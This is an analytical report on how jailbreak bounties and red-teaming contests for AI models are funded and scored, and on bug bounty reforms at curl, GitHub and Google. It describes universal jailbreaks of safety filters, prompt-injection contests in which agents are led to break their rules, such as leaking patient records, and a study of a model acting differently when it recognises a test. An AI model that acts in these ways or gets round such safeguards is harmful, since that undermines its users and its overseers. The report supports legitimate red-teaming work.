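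The second finder is still better off here than in OpenAI's 2025 rounds. She can earn the full amount if her jailbreak is different enough from the first. In an OpenAI round that reserved the prize for the first finder, she could have received only a discretionary award, even for a completely different method.

### Invited testing: 113 reports and no universal jailbreak

Anthropic has published far more about its results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) was the first detailed account. The paper is named after the filters Anthropic was testing, which are separate models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

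About 800 people applied to attack the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement, and estimated that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a version of the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try once more.

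Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine cleared more than six of the ten questions, but none cleared all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report cleared more than five, and the most successful participant cleared six across all their reports. One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on an error in how Anthropic had installed the filters.

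Anthropic had promised up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report cleared. It paid $95,000 in all, including nearly $3,000 for answering surveys about hours worked. The remaining $92,000 averages about $800 per report.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and those surveys that participants worked about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. On the central estimate, Anthropic paid them a little under $20 per hour. If it had offered only a single prize for clearing all ten questions, they would have earned nothing, because no one cleared all ten.

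The partial results also helped Anthropic see where its protection was weakest, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. But according to Sharma and colleagues, many of the best reports seem to have exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the filters. Paying by score can encourage this, because some participants will look for the easiest way to raise their score.

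The payment rule also gave participants little reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, because they had already earned their money. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that people might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. The 2026 terms give researchers a reason to keep improving their attacks by paying on a sliding scale for detail and accuracy.

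The result is also weaker evidence about ordinary use than the number of hours suggests, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and was far too strict to release.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to break a protected version of Claude. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending roughly 3,700 hours across more than 300,000 chats. The demonstration had eight questions, all about chemical weapons.

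Anthropic has also used one-time prizes. Its eight-level jailbreaking challenge opened on 3 February without a prize. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed every level in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because that jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions and included parts of one answer. The money may have attracted more effort, but by then participants had also spent more time learning the system.

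Two of the four entrants won the set prizes. The other two, one of whom had found the borderline-universal jailbreak, had no claim to any money. Anthropic paid them both anyway "to recognize the effort", which raised the total from $30,000 to $55,000. It did not publish how it divided the extra $25,000.

This is probably the best public example of how much a discretionary award can pay someone who comes too late for a prize. But it comes from one small public event with four successful entrants, and OpenAI might be less generous.

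Participants had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. On a live product, Anthropic could have investigated users who repeatedly set off the filters and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

In a later summary, Anthropic wrote that participants in a bounty on its first-generation filters found one universal jailbreak. It presumably meant this demonstration, since the invited testing had produced none.

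### Later results from Anthropic

Participants had more success against a later version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared several generations of filters by counting serious jailbreaks, defined as those that drew answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Filters | Queries by testers | Serious jailbreaks | Per million queries |
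|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks in the first row got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, after an average of 27 hours each. Only one did so against the second system, and it took 100 hours. For the two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues reported that no single jailbreak got answers to every question that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's, which is a stricter standard. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak that met that standard.

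The system in the first row protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in the May 2025 bounty, so most of its 13 serious jailbreaks probably came from that round. If all four jailbreaks that cleared every question had earned the $25,000 maximum, Anthropic would have paid $100,000, compared with $25,000 if it had rewarded only the first.

Paying for each new universal jailbreak would have cost Anthropic more, but it would have given the company a rough measurement of how often its safeguards fail. A first-only prize produces at most one success, which is too little data to compare two systems.

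Even these counts are small. If the second system had been no better than the first, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The evidence for the two-stage version is stronger, since chance would have produced five or fewer about one time in twenty. Anthropic also changed the questions and the structure of the bounty for that version, so some of the difference may come from the rewards.

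A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A company that relied only on its bounty would have overestimated the system's safety, and an unclaimed one-time prize could mislead a company in the same way.

### The case for paying for each new one

The best argument for Anthropic's schedule is how the company uses the reports. Anthropic lists the bounty among the safeguards for its AI Safety Level 3, which sets stricter protections for models that might help somebody make a weapon. Under its 2026 terms, the programme aims to find universal jailbreaks, assess the safeguards continuously and test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects attacks. A one-time prize would pay for the first aim but do little for the other two once somebody had won it.

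Continuous payment also fits a product that keeps changing. Each time Anthropic updates a filter or releases a model, earlier results become less informative. Researchers who already know the system can start testing again without waiting for another competition.

Google's worry about an endless supply of jailbreaks applies here too, but judging by Anthropic's published numbers, the risk seems to have been manageable for universal jailbreaks in a narrow field. These jailbreaks took tens of hours to find, and there were only a few. The risk would be much greater if AI tools made the search much faster, or if Anthropic paid the same amount for ordinary jailbreaks. Anthropic also protects itself by controlling the score and deciding what counts as novel, but this leaves researchers less certain of what they will be paid.

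### A separate programme for cyber jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic added a programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported the plan at the start of that month, along with a proposal for AI companies to rate jailbreaks on a common scale. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, described the programme as a paid bounty. However, neither the post nor Anthropic's announcement gave any amounts, and Anthropic asked only for submissions "for our review".

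The draft scale runs from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which may be raised but not lowered. A jailbreak that gives attackers only what they could already get is rated 0, whatever its other scores would have been.

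Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that helped a model discover it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic tied payments to this scale, a researcher could lose money because other companies' tools had improved while she was working.

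### Secrecy for people who are not paid

Secrecy rules matter most to a researcher whose report earns nothing. In the rounds from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, responses, findings and communications. For the permanent programme, OpenAI has announced only that participants will sign an agreement.

Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not disclose anything else about the programme, including jailbreaks (even those Anthropic has fixed), the test questions, details of the filters, information about the models and the names of other participants.

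Neither company's published terms make an exception to confidentiality for unpaid reports. The researcher who cleared all ten questions two days too late could receive nothing from OpenAI and still be unable to publish her method, show it to an employer or ask other experts whether the decision was fair. In Anthropic's programme, she could at least put her participation on her CV.

Anthropic may also use, store and publish participants' submissions indefinitely without owing them anything more. So it could reject a jailbreak as too similar to an earlier one, pay nothing, and still use the report to train its filters. That may be efficient for Anthropic, but it gives researchers good reason to want a clear definition of "novel" before they start.

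There is a strong case for keeping jailbreak methods secret. Publishing a working way to extract information about biological weapons could endanger many people, and attackers might adapt even a repaired jailbreak to another company's model. These risks do not explain why a participant should be barred from announcing that she had cleared all the questions, provided she left out how. After the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic published the number of successes and the total paid, named the winners and described their strategies in general terms.

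For serious flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software and reports from January 2027, it will publish details after 30 days instead of the previous 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic reasons that if one AI model has found a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

The same could be true of jailbreaks, which would weaken the argument that secrecy keeps them from people who would misuse them. But publishing a software flaw lets users install a repair or take other precautions, whereas chatbot users can do almost nothing about a jailbreak. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each jailbreak's existence and severity after a fixed period but keep the prompt secret.

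Researchers outside the private programmes can at least argue their case in public. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's unverified complaint that Anthropic had not answered his emails about jailbreaks he had described in July.

After a researcher shared examples of what were supposed to be dangerous answers from Fable 5, Anthropic said that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to Kovacs of SecurityWeek. A participant who received the same reply under a non-disclosure agreement could dispute it only with Anthropic.

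## Fixed prize pools in red-teaming competitions

Anthropic's public demonstration cost the company almost twice the prize money it had announced. A competition with a fixed prize pool avoids such overruns because the organiser sets the total in advance, along with a closing date and rules for dividing the money.

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs many of these competitions on a public platform called the Arena. In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). The competition, IPI Black, focuses on prompt injections and offers $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2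 November. Under the Arena's rules, a person has to direct each AI agent under test. If someone ignores a misbehaving agent, Gray Swan bars them from that competition and later ones.

Gray Swan's earlier competitions show in more detail how it scores attacks and divides the money.

### Why fix the total

A pool lets a company pay for flaws that are too common for an ordinary bounty. In Gray Swan's 2025 agent competition, entrants made more than 62,000 successful attacks and the sponsors paid $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Paying $250 for each one, the lowest reward in OpenAI's safety bounty, would have cost more than $15 million. No bounty would have paid for them all, since many would have been duplicates, but someone would have had to identify the duplicates. Google's worry about an infinite supply of jailbreaks doesn't apply to the cost of a pool, because extra successes reduce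 the size of each share without raising the total.

A closing date lets the organiser book judges for a few weeks and compare models that people attacked over the same period. It can also limit how long entrants must keep their attacks private. Entrants in the 2025 competition could disclose theirs 30 days after it closed, while participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty need permission to disclose theirs.

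A pool can also pay many people, which matters more as the work gets harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. If fewer people enter, each can expect a larger share of the same pool.

The shares can still be small. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* described a security engineer who had earned $10,000 on the Arena in almost a year. He had taken part in more than 1,000 challenges, so he averaged less than $10 per challenge.

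### The agent competition of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a competition to make AI agents break their own rules. The paper on the results, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), describes 44 scenarios and 22 models, whose names the entrants could not see. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep patients' records private.

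A "break" meant getting one model to do the forbidden thing in one scenario. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, which produced more than 62,000 breaks, or about one in every 29 attempts. Automated judges gave a verdict immediately, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* set out five kinds of award:

| Award | Total | How Gray Swan divided it |
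|---|---|---|
| Rank by number of breaks | $86,000 | Top 40 in each of the first two weekly waves, top 60 in the third, top 100 overall |
| Payment per break | $45,000 | An equal amount for each break, up to the first 15,000 |
| First to break a whole wave | $25,800 | $300 to the first person to succeed in every scenario of a wave on one model |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
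| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 to each of the first 50 new users to achieve a break |

Half the prize money depended on rank. Prizes fell gradually from $2,000 for first place overall to $500 each for sixth to tenth. Entrants earned no extra points for breaking the same model again in the same scenario.

The payment per break fell as the number of breaks rose. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks in the first two waves would have earned $5 each from the $15,000 set aside for those waves. The third and fourth waves each had their own $15,000. Even if the limit of 15,000 paid breaks applied separately to each of these three sums, at least 17,000 breaks earned nothing from them. If someone won less than $100 in total, Gray Swan carried the money over to later competitions.

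Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people won money. The top ten won about $53,700, or 31% of the pool, and the other 151 averaged about $780. The highest earner placed fourth overall and won $9,262, of which $1,250 was for rank, so the other awards could be worth much more than the one for rank.

The first five entrants all finished with 924 breaks, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 44 scenarios times 21 models, they had probably run out of targets that counted.

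Other organisers give more of the prize money to fewer contestants. In a 2026 software hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, the first contestant to compromise a listed target wins the prize for it. The security company CrowdStrike divided its $100,000 AI contest in 2026 into three rounds and rewarded the highest score at the end of each. These rules are easier to follow than Gray Swan's, but a contestant who comes second may get nothing for weeks of work.

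### What one more success is worth

A smaller Gray Swan contest with $40,000 in prizes shows how a pool can favour new targets over familiar ones. It set aside $3,000 for each of five anonymised models and divided each sum equally among the breaks of that model:

| Model's name in the contest | Breaks | Payment per break |
|---|---|---|
| Electric Bird Mega | 1,723 | $1.74 |
| Lightning Grasshopper Magical | 1,331 | $2.25 |
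| Ice Wolf Legendary | 1,312 | $2.29 |
| Steel Shrimp Bold | 1,120 | $2.68 |
| Paper Salmon Stellar | 271 | $11.07 |

Suppose an entrant has already broken Electric Bird Mega and has time for one more success. Another break there would earn her about $1.74. A first break of Paper Salmon Stellar would earn her about $11.03, more than six times as much, since hers would be the 272nd. A separate $10,000 fund rewarded the quickest people to break every model at least once, so a first success on her last remaining model might also have earned her a speed award.

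Separate sums for each model have another useful effect. If entrants are equally skilled and make *N* attempts on a model, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, they can expect *pN* breaks. The expected payment for one attempt is then

*p* × $3,000 ÷ (*pN*) = $3,000 ÷ *N*

Entrants earn the most per attempt on the model that others have tried least, regardless of how hard it is to break. This holds only for the first 3,000 breaks of each model, because Gray Swan paid nothing for later ones.

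However, the same contest gave $500 to each of the 20 people with the most jailbreaks. Somebody just outside the top 20 could therefore win another $500 with an easy jailbreak worth $1.74. Rank awards like this can weaken the incentive to attack harder models.

### OpenAI's contest on Kaggle

OpenAI ignored the number of successes in its own competition, which opened on 5 August 2025 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. It offered $500,000 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that OpenAI wanted "novel" vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before.

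Each team could have up to five members and submit one entry with at most five distinct findings. According to Turkmenportal, a regional news site, OpenAI would split the pool equally among ten winning teams, giving each $50,000. A team with one excellent finding could therefore earn as much as a team with five.

The judges came from OpenAI and other laboratories. They scored entries on the severity and breadth of the harm, novelty, and whether others could reproduce the result, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Teams also had to explain how they found the flaws. Under these criteria, one new and far-reaching flaw could beat five familiar ones.

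The limit on findings also kept the judging manageable. More than 600 teams entered, so the judges had at most about 3,000 findings to review in the 16 days scheduled. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants. Since teams had at most five members, a large share of those people probably never submitted anything.

The successful entries resembled research papers more than ordinary bug reports. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, won a top-ten place for work on agents built on the model. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the blogger ndurner reports that another winning entry showed the model could fail to prioritise instructions from the right source. The blogger received an honourable mention for studying how the model behaved differently when it appeared to recognise a test. The team from MCML,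 a German research centre, examined safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning. Winners and honourable mentions presented their work at a symposium in October.

A fixed pool probably fit better here than OpenAI's usual payment for repairs, because OpenAI cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It can still use the findings when it trains its next model.

This design disadvantages the teams that just miss out. The pool averaged about $830 for each of the 600 entries, but only about one team in 60 received any of it. The eleventh-best team earned no prize money and could not have known beforehand how the judges would weigh a new flaw against a more harmful one.

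### Many easy breaks

Counting successes may reward people for exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from a later Gray Swan competition with a $40,000 pool. In that competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. A few skilled entrants had a disproportionate effect on the results. One person made 63 successful attacks with nearly identical wording, across 21 scenarios and nine models.

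Dziemian and colleagues had removed only exact copies aimed at the same model in the same scenario, so the 63 attacks still counted separately. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, which could mean that entrants kept finding new weaknesses or that they kept reusing old ones. For several models, successes began to climb faster partway through, and Dziemian and colleagues suspected that entrants had found something effective and used it repeatedly.

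A flat price also undervalues the hardest breaks. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, had a success rate of 0% on Opus. Sponsors therefore learned about many models from a break of the strongest one, but often learned little about the strong models from a break of a weak one.

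Organisers can reduce the problem by not counting repeats, as Gray Swan did in the 2025 agent competition. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the easiest model to break, with 4,951 breaks in 76,228 attempts, and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest, with 1,613 breaks in 110,089 attempts. At a flat price per break, the average attempt on the Llama model would have earned more than four times as much as one on the Claude model. Yet entrants made 44% more attempts on the Claude model, probably because those who had finished with the easy models had to break the hard ones to keep moving up the leaderboard.

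Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest with a $10,000 prize pool. Each level began at 40,000 points, and Microsoft adjusted a team's score according to how early it had first solved the level. Teams also earned more points for levels that few others had solved. This scoring favoured hard levels without requiring judges to decide which attacks were original.

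Some contests have judges choose the winners. At the 2025 DEF CON hacker conference, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks its judges found most interesting, and told entrants that speed would not matter. An earlier DEF CON challenge focused on major flaws instead of one-off jailbreaks and had a grand prize for the best single submission, according to an account its winner wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Judging works for a handful of prizes, but judges could hardly have assessed the originality of 62,000 breaks.

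Easy breaks also have some value, because a sponsor may want to know how common they are. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the success rate of attacks ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. NIST, whose AI centre helped analyse the data, considers such results useful evidence of how robust current models are. A bounty that paid only for the first report of each flaw would not produce these rates.

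The competition's results are a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed. Entrants could read the agent's whole conversation before attacking, and they chose which models to spend time on. Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. A competition can pay for an attack that succeeds only once, while OpenAI's safety bounty sets a reproducibility threshold.

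### After the closing date

The agent competition closed on 6 April 2025, so anyone who found a new break the next day could not win any of the $171,800 in prizes. A standing bounty has no such deadline. Gray Swan points out that its challenges stay open after the prize deadline, so people can keep testing models and improving their ratings. Its *Proving Ground* also offers new challenges every Wednesday, which Gray Swan presents as training for paid competitions and a way to build a professional reputation.

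Ratings may keep people in practice, but they give a researcher little reason to hand over a valuable new attack when she could save it for the next competition. Dziemian and colleagues hope to run their competition every quarter. That would shorten the wait to three months at most, but the companies would still not know about the flaw during that time. The next competition might also be on a different subject. For example, Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, which ran from November to December 2025 with $100,000 in cash and prizes, was about using coding agents to break into computer networks.

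The organisers of the agent competition selected 4,700 successful attacks as a standard test and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. The laboratories that sponsored the competition received the full set of attacks to test their future models. Outsiders learned less, because seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at the laboratories' request.

According to Forbes, Gray Swan uses data from the Arena to train an automated attacker called Shade and a commercial filter called Cygnal. In the rules of the 2025 competition, Gray Swan had told entrants that it did not train its defences on their attacks. Anyone entering a later competition should check whether this still applies.

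## Limiting reports and paying proven researchers more

A prize pool limits what a company spends on rewards, but someone still has to check the entries. Gray Swan left most of that work to automated judges. Software companies usually give it to engineers, and since 2025 people using AI tools have sent some companies far more reports than their engineers can handle. Several programmes have responded by limiting who may submit, asking for stronger proof, or moving money towards researchers they already trust. Their rules cover software in general, so only some suit flaws in AI models.

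### The cost of checking reports

The curl project shows how quickly checking reports can become a bigger burden than paying rewards. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, wrote that the project had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities since 2019 and paid researchers over $100,000, or about $1,150 each. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

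If 15% of reports are valid, the team has to check about seven to find one real vulnerability, and at 5% it has to check 20. If each check took an engineer one hour, at $100 an hour, the cost of finding each real vulnerability would rise from about $670 to $2,000, well above the average reward. A higher reward would not solve this problem and might attract more worthless reports.

Someone who sends a bad report earns no bounty but loses almost nothing by trying. Writing a convincing report used to take hours, which discouraged people who hadn't found a vulnerability. In an account of curl's decision, CoClaw described the old bounty as a model that "no longer filtered for effort".

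Convincing fake reports can also waste a lot of time. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* describes a fabricated report so vivid that engineers at Sophos, a security software company, spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce the bug. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its public programme, or about 19%. It argues that programmes should reward depth, such as a realistic attack that combines several flaws, instead of the number of bugs.

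GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes problems with reports that lacked a working demonstration, presented attacks that failed under scrutiny, or covered findings that GitHub's published rules already excluded. Some other programmes had closed because of similar problems, but GitHub decided to keep its bounty open and demand better reports.

### GitHub's two price lists

In July 2026, GitHub divided its bounty into a public programme and a permanent, invitation-only "VIP" programme. GitHub already had an invited tier and had published its entry criteria (GitHub, 2023). The new rules apply to reports submitted from 27 July, while reports already in the queue keep the previous terms.

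| Severity | Public programme | VIP programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub replaced its payout ranges with fixed public amounts, saying the ranges left researchers uncertain and created extra work for its staff. It can still add a bonus for exceptional work. VIP researchers also get faster responses and work more closely with GitHub's engineers.

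If a researcher found a way to read other customers' private code and GitHub rated the flaw as high severity, she would earn $5,000 in the public programme and $20,000 in the VIP programme for the same report. The extra $15,000 rewards her earlier work, since the flaw is just as dangerous whoever finds it.

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub cut public payouts by at least half at every severity level. A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. The VIP payment for a critical flaw starts at roughly the top of that range, so the change mostly affects researchers outside the VIP tier.

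The large gap between the two lists could also encourage researchers to delay reports. Two high-severity findings are enough to qualify for the VIP tier. A newcomer with five would earn $25,000 by reporting them all at once, unless GitHub applied VIP rates to reports already in its queue when it invited her. If she reported two, waited for her invitation and then reported the other three, she would earn $70,000. Another researcher might report one of the remaining flaws first, but the extra $45,000 is a strong incentive to wait.

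### Newcomers and minor findings

GitHub allows only four initial reports from anyone who falls below a threshold on HackerOne's "signal", a score based on how a researcher's earlier reports turned out.

One objection is that the requirement shuts out newcomers, who may notice things that regular participants miss. GitHub replied that it "isn't a wall against new researchers" and that four reports are enough for someone with a genuine finding to show it. It also described the public programme as a route into the VIP tier.

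The reply is fairly convincing for careful newcomers. If each of a newcomer's reports independently has a 50% chance of being valid, she has a 94% chance of at least one valid report in four. If each has a 5% chance, that falls to 19%. The limit therefore mostly affects people who send many bad reports, as GitHub intended. The reply is less convincing on the complaint about money, since a newcomer whose first submission is an excellent critical finding still earns at most a third of the VIP rate.

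GitHub's criteria for the VIP tier are open to a different objection. A researcher can qualify in any of four ways:

| Findings needed | Total reward at public rates |
|---|---|
| One critical | $10,000 |
| Two high | $10,000 |
| Four medium | $8,000 |
| Seven low | $1,750 |

The last route requires findings that GitHub itself values far less than those the other routes require. GitHub pays 20 times as much for a high-severity flaw as for a low-severity one, but seven low-severity flaws count as much towards entry as two high-severity ones. A researcher who wants VIP rates might reasonably look for seven low-severity flaws instead of one high-severity flaw.

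GitHub says it built the criteria around "demonstrated, consistent quality" and told researchers: "You don't earn more by submitting more. You earn more by submitting better." Letting researchers qualify with seven low-severity findings doesn't fit that advice well, but there is a sensible reason for it. Seven valid reports show that GitHub's engineers can usually trust what a researcher sends, while one critical finding might be luck. Researchers also can't reach seven findings in their first four submissions, so anyone taking this route has to earn an adequate signal score along the way.

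Fixed prices also make severity ratings more important. In the VIP tier, raising a flaw's rating from medium to high adds $12,500 to the payment, and a higher rating could have helped a public researcher enter the tier sooner. Stenberg complained that many people who report flaws to curl try to make their findings sound critical and argue about it at length. GitHub will probably need the clearer explanations of its ratings that it has promised.

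### curl without rewards

The curl project went further than GitHub and stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, though it still accepted them. In mid-January, the team had received seven reports within 16 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* wrote that none of them described a vulnerability, although some identified real bugs.

The team considered milder measures first. On the curl mailing list (2025), one person suggested reviewing reports only from people with a positive HackerOne reputation, much as GitHub later did. Stenberg wrote in January that the reputation system and the platform's settings had not been enough to stop the bad reports. He also rejected an entry fee, because international payments and refunds would create work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

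Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but HackerOne's figures made this less certain. Over the previous year, the number of reports to other open-source programmes that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly, so something besides money must have made curl a more attractive target.

The number of reports fell after the bounty ended. On 12 February, Stenberg said it was too early to draw conclusions, and some worthless AI-written reports were still arriving. The team had moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying bounties.

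By 22 April, the quality of reports had recovered. Stenberg wrote that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. If the share describing real vulnerabilities tripled while the number of reports doubled, the team was confirming about six times as many vulnerabilities, but also checking nearly 80% more reports that did not describe a real one.

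Ending the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement. AI tools had also become much better, and almost every report now involved AI. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Ruby and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which is hard to attribute to curl ending its bounty.

The better reports made the team busier. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote in May that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his working time on them. A programme's staff can learn to reject false reports quickly, but each real vulnerability needs a fix, a test and a public explanation.

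The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. He later said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no attack that had resulted from it, but said it was too early to be sure.

Pausing all reports is a crude limit because it blocks excellent reports along with worthless ones. On 15 September, six weeks after the team started accepting reports again, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The team shortened its release cycle by two weeks to fix it, and the October release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). If Tong had found the flaw in early July, she would have had to wait weeks to report it through the normal channel.

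From 26 October, curl asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explained how the team labels these reports and invited outsiders to challenge the team's ratings. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the flaws, but thought this tolerable for minor problems. The team still handles serious ones privately.

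By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as its bounty had rewarded in nearly seven years. Somebody often pays for the research in another way, so this does not mean that unpaid programmes work better. Anthropic, for example, runs a scanner that searches open-source projects for flaws. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November, of which the team confirmed five, and another 36 were ordinary bugs. He considered the reports high in quality but thought they described bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

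A project can receive more good reports than it can handle. In the spring, HackerOne said that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted" in open source, according to longform.social. Node.js stopped paying rewards after it lost funding from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had also paid for curl's bounties. HackerOne's earlier comparison showed no large rise in reports to Node, so a programme can lose its rewards because of a problem that is worse in other projects.

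### Google asks for stronger proof

Google first tried to filter reports about its open-source software by asking for better evidence. According to Google's statement, as quoted in Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, it would require stronger proof for "certain tiers", such as a reproduction in its automated testing service OSS-Fuzz or a fix that the software's maintainers had already accepted. In March 2026, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* reported a broader change, in which Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to its programme for open-source software.

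This was apparently not enough, since Google suspended the reports altogether in October. Like curl's July pause, the suspension also keeps out researchers who could have met the higher standard.

Google kept its Chrome browser bounty open but changed the rewards. It now pays a base reward of $500 for a memory-safety flaw, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. It pays more if an attacker could easily reach the flaw and if the researcher shows more fully that it can be exploited. Researchers pointed out that some rewards were now a tenth of their previous size, according to Kovacs.

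Google wanted short reports with a working reproduction and the files needed to confirm it, because it said AI had made long write-ups effortless and its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest repairs. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google denied trying to save money and expected its total rewards to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. The total could rise even if Google pays less for a crash whose consequences haven't been explored, as long as it pays enough more for demonstrated attacks.

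The Chrome rules avoid one of the main objections to GitHub's reform, which pays more to researchers with a good record. Google's multipliers depend on the flaw and the proof, so a newcomer with a complete demonstration can earn as much as a veteran.

But stronger proof can be dangerous to collect. Companies have traditionally asked researchers to stop once they have basic evidence, to keep them from exploring private systems or opening customers' files. Sophos thinks programmes may need to let trusted researchers go further under controlled conditions. If so, a rule based only on proof would still depend on a group of approved researchers.

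### Applying these limits to AI models

Checking reports takes staff time at AI companies too, and some already favour researchers they know. OpenAI pays loyalty bonuses in its security bounty, and both OpenAI and Anthropic select who may enter their jailbreak programmes. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* notes that the Chrome bounty now has categories for flaws in AI features, so the programmes for software and AI overlap.

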